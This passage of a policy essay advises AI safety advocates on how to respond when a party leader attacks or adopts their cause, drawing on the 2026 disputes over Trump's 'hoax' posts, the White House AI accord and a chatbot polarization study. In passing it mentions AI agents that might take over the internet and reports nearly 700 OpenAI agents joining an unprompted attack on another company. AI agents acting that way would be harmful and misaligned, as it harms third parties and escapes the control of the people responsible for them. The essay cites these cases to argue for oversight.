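Trump first responded on 10 September, when reporters asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said he had none, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He was more worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. The same day, Barack Obama told a Democratic fundraiser that AI should move to the centre of the party's agenda.

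On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, a Democrat and former White House chief of staff, immediately used the essay to attack Trump, who he said had "nodded off again".

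Two days later Trump posted that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In another post he blamed the "Radical Left Dumocrats". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump was recasting a complicated debate in the partisan language he used for the Russia investigation and his impeachments. The posts gave Republican voters who had never thought about AI safety a clear cue from their leader.

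Many Republican politicians did not adopt Trump's stance. More than a dozen lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Ralph Norman of South Carolina, usually close to Trump, agreed with Tillis. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Other Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported the following week.

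On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". That morning he had promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks it, as Rozen and Alper (2026) noted in *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*.

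On 4 October, Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its reported charter gives it 120 days to produce a report. One question for the task force is whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. In November its members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents but announced no compulsory rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

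The companies met the task force again on 3 December and agreed on dates for the accord's four commitments. The first two columns below draw on The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The third column lists what advocates might still want from a law.

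| Commitment | Date | What a law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and against models hacking in unintended ways | Process announced by 31 December; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Standards that the companies do not write themselves |
| An internal team to check the controls | 31 December | Protection for staff who report problems |
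| An outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December | Published findings, and limits on dismissing an auditor |
| Review by an independent committee of the board | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January | A duty to send serious findings to the government |

### The critics' arguments

Trump mainly argues that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same case against a moratorium. If Trump is right that America leads by about a year, a three-month halt would use up a quarter of the lead, assuming China continued at full speed. The setback could be much larger if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. Many people in the industry believe that the first company to achieve this will be impossible to catch, according to the Los Angeles Times. Amodei gave rapid self-improvement as a reason to slow down, because people might lose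 control of it.

This is a strong argument against a halt by one country. Advocates of a halt need to explain how they would get China to join, and they have little evidence that it would. China's spy chief warned on 14 September that AI could endanger Communist Party rule. This suggests that Beijing has its own reasons to want control over AI, but not that it would accept a pause. The argument is much weaker against incident reports and outside audits, since a company can do both while it keeps developing models.

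David Sacks thinks the companies want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms can afford and newer rivals cannot. Trump made almost the opposite point, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Regulation might protect the companies if it is mild or ruin them if it is strict, but the same rule is unlikely to do both.

Industry leaders have sometimes asked for regulation that suited them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its competitors complained that limits on advertising would lock in its lead. Health campaigners backed the law anyway, and it passed the Senate 79 to 17. So a company's self-interest is a reason to read a bill closely, but it doesn't make the bill bad. Advocates can answer much of the regulatory capture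 argument by supporting duties that apply only to the largest developers. They can also oppose an antitrust exemption, which Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley have both rejected.

Critics also doubt the motives of the people giving the warnings. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks called Coxon's resignation "orchestrated". Coxon does not seem to have resigned for money, since he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. He could still have coordinated with others, and his giving up the stock is not evidence about the motives of Amodei, whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

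Sacks's better argument is that AI companies' wish to slow down is not purely altruistic, because they face enormous lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He may well be right. But a company would fear such lawsuits only if its products could do that much damage, so the argument supports the claim that the danger is real.

Sacks and some advocates could agree on a remedy. Sacks objects to a government approval process that would replace product liability, and Hawley wants companies to pay for the harm their AI agents cause. A bill that made companies clearly liable for such harm would answer Sacks's objection better than a licensing bill would. But it would not be enough for safety advocates, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

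Johnson defended the president by saying that the hoax was the claim that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". He clearly meant the claim that everyone will be dead by then, and most people who worry about AI would partly agree with him. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive. The disagreement is over whether the risk is anywhere near one in ten, and how much a country should do about a risk of that size. Advocates make Johnson's reply easier to give when they speak as if extinction were certain.

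### Four ways to respond to an attack

Democrats gave the sharpest direct answers. Senator Ruben Gallego said that if AI's only guardrail was a strong and smart president, "we're doomed". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was much more conciliatory on Fox News, where he said he was grateful for the president's attention and asked for a "commonsense safety framework", according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*.

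Clark's politeness did not end the hostility. At the end of the month, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) still described Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". But because Clark had been polite, Anthropic could sign the accord two weeks later without taking anything back. Gallego's joke probably pleased people who already disliked Trump, but it gave Republicans no reason to support an AI law. An advocacy group that repeated it would have sounded like part of the Democratic campaign.

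Few campaign groups' replies to the posts are on record. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes a statement by Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, who said that "we can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself" and asked for strict regulation. Greer criticized the executives, not the president. Many of Trump's supporters share Greer's distrust of the industry, although Sacks would reject strict regulation.

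A direct reply works best when it answers the claim and leaves the president's character alone. An invented example might read:

> We agree with the president that America should stay ahead of China. This summer nearly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on another company, and nobody had told them to. We ask him to support a law that makes AI companies report incidents like this promptly.

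The reply starts with something the group believes and does not repeat the word "hoax", which would otherwise end up in the headline. A group that wants to halt AI development should not use the reply's first sentence unless it also explains how its plan would keep America ahead.

A non-partisan group is safer letting allies in the leader's own party respond. When Tillis says the danger is real, a Republican voter cannot dismiss it as partisan. Bannon also answered the China argument at the Pro-Human Assembly, objecting to people treating every opponent of faster development as a supporter of Beijing. Advocates can help by sending friendly offices the facts within hours and offering an expert for interviews. They should not write a senator's statement and then present it as an independent view.

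Republican dissent did not lead to a law. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring a kill switch for AI systems. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, blocked it, saying it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day. Kennedy told Fox News that his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for doing anything, according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026). Telling a reporter that AI is dangerous is easier than voting for a particular bill. Paul's complaint about haste was reasonable, though, and a bill that had been through a committee would have been harder to stop that way.

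The *Los Angeles Times* column cites a Politico report that some Democratic strategists advised candidates to go soft on AI to avoid angering the industry's election spenders. An advocacy group has a better reason to keep quiet for a day or two, since a response can draw more attention to an attack. That reason hardly applied in September, when every major news outlet was covering the president's call to a conference of thousands of technology executives, in which he said that the robots would not be taking over. Silence from safety groups would have left Trump and his Democratic opponents to explain the issue to everyone else. Nobody can measure how well silence worked, because groups that stay silent leave no record.

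Groups can be more useful by continuing to talk about the subject without discussing the leader. They could have spent that week giving local newspapers and Republican offices a plain account of the OpenAI attack and turned down television debates about whether Trump was fit to manage AI.

The accord is an example of giving a leader a version of the policy that he can claim as his own. Trump compared it to a constitution and pointed out that he had signed it as president. It calls for outside audits, which safety advocates had wanted for years, and says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Republicans who want to vote for compulsory audits can therefore say that they are finishing what Trump began.

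This was the only response that produced written commitments with dates, but that doesn't show that courtesy caused them. Between the posts and the signing, Republicans had also objected in public, and companies had disclosed further incidents. According to Cyprus Mail's *Trump, tech giants agree voluntary AI safety standards* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. The midterm election was five weeks away. The signers also had access that no charity has, and one of them, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a pro-Trump super PAC.

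A version of the cause that a leader can claim as their own may also be too weak to matter. Safety advocates told Rozen and Alper that Trump wanted to show he was responding to voters without restricting the industry. Sacks declared that the companies were now "accepting responsibility", as if the work were done. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Advocates could follow his example by praising a specific step and saying in the same sentence what is still missing. The deadlines make this easier, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor.

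An organisation can use several of these responses at once. In September, it could sensibly have replied briefly on the substance, had Republican allies answer the charge of a hoax, and sent the White House a proposal that Trump could present as his own. The record suggests this would have done little harm, but it is unknown whether it would have changed Trump's behaviour.

### When a party's leaders embrace the cause

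A party leader's praise can tie a cause to one party as effectively as an attack can. Obama reportedly told Democrats he would make AI the "centerpiece" of his agenda if he were running again. RedState, a conservative site, presented this as evidence that Democrats wanted to use AI to win elections. Thune said Democrats were "clearly" trying to politicise the issue, days after saying that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him. Thune had an interest in blaming Democrats for stalled talks, but their campaign speeches made the accusation easier to believe.

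Advocates can't refuse this help, and mostly shouldn't want to. Democrats will chair every congressional committee from January, and a bill needs a chair who cares about it. Advocates should accept help with legislation but decline to help with campaigning. Suppose a Democratic chair invites a safety group to a hearing on AI audits and also to a press conference called "Trump's AI failure". The group should testify at the hearing, send the same evidence to the committee's senior Republican, and stay away from the press conference. It can tell the chair that the bill needs Republican votes, and that appearing at the press conference would make the group less useful in finding them.

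A group should also credit officials of both parties for particular actions, such as Trump if the auditors are in place on time, or Democrats for a good bill. It should be willing to criticise its friends too. If a Democratic bill had weaker audits than the accord and the group kept quiet, it would confirm its critics' suspicion that it is partisan. Acting this way will lose the group some goodwill. A leader who has taken a political risk for a cause may resent hearing its supporters thank his opponent, so the group would be wise to warn his office first.

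The same rules apply if the leader is Trump. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* says that the task force will consult public interest groups and religious organisations. It has 120 days to report, which means around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The task force is already considering compulsory incident reports, so advocates should send it a proposal for them. Taking part does not oblige them to call the accord sufficient. Two Democratic representatives have criticised the task force, Lori Trahan because Congress has not authorised it and Josh Gottheimer because it might turn out to be public relations. A group that publishes its submission can show them that it asked Trump for the same law it wants from Congress.

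Leaders also leave office or change their minds. Amodei's essay and Trump's accord were 17 days apart, and the president's view could change as much again by the spring. Commitments that depend on one leader's approval are therefore worth turning into law while that leader still supports them.

### An experiment on challenging partisan expectations

If Republicans expect only Democrats to worry about AI, it might help to show them otherwise. Kim, Seckin and colleagues tested the general idea in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (June 2026), with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant wrote down an opinion on a political issue of their choice, then discussed the issue with an AI chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak for the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree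 with the participant. This let them separate the effect of party from the effect of opinion, which is hard to do with human partners because the two usually go together.

They used scales from 0 to 100 to measure how much warmer people felt towards their own party than the other, and how far apart people thought the parties were on the chosen issue. Before the conversation, the averages were 47.5 and 49.5 points respectively. The table shows the effect of the two surprising conversations, compared with talking to a chatbot from one's own party that agreed.

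| Chatbot | Change in the warmth gap | Change in how far apart the parties seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 |

People who talked to an opponent who agreed with them felt warmer towards the other party, whereas those who talked to an ally who disagreed felt cooler towards their own. Among Republicans, only talking to the agreeing opponent had a statistically significant effect. Talking to an opponent who disagreed also narrowed the warmth gap by 3 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers included only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's opinion.

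None of the conversations noticeably changed anyone's opinion on the issue. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared. Participants also enjoyed the surprising conversations less than talking to an agreeable chatbot from their own party, so few people are likely to seek them out.

The most relevant result for AI safety advocates is the change in how far apart people thought the parties were. A Republican who is already uneasy about AI could learn from a Democrat's agreement that the parties are closer than he thought. That would not persuade a Republican who thinks the danger is a hoax. Tillis contradicting Trump resembles the other surprising conversation, in which an ally disagrees, and that one did not clearly work on Republicans. But a senator may influence voters more than a chatbot, and voters also learn from his statement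 that their party has no single position. In other studies, learning this made people rely on party less.

Reading a press release also affects people much less than a conversation about an issue they have chosen. Publicising cross-party agreement is still worth doing because it is cheap and unlikely to backfire. Advocates should name particular Republicans and Democrats who support the same measure, because in the earlier experiment on an energy law, a general claim that the parties agreed made no difference. They should also repeat the message every few weeks, since the effects faded quickly, and use new names when they can. A group that already runs a split-sample poll comparing a Democratic sponsor with a Republican one could add a third version in which Tillis and a Democratic senator propose the law together. A month later, it could ask all respondents which party they associate with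 AI safety.
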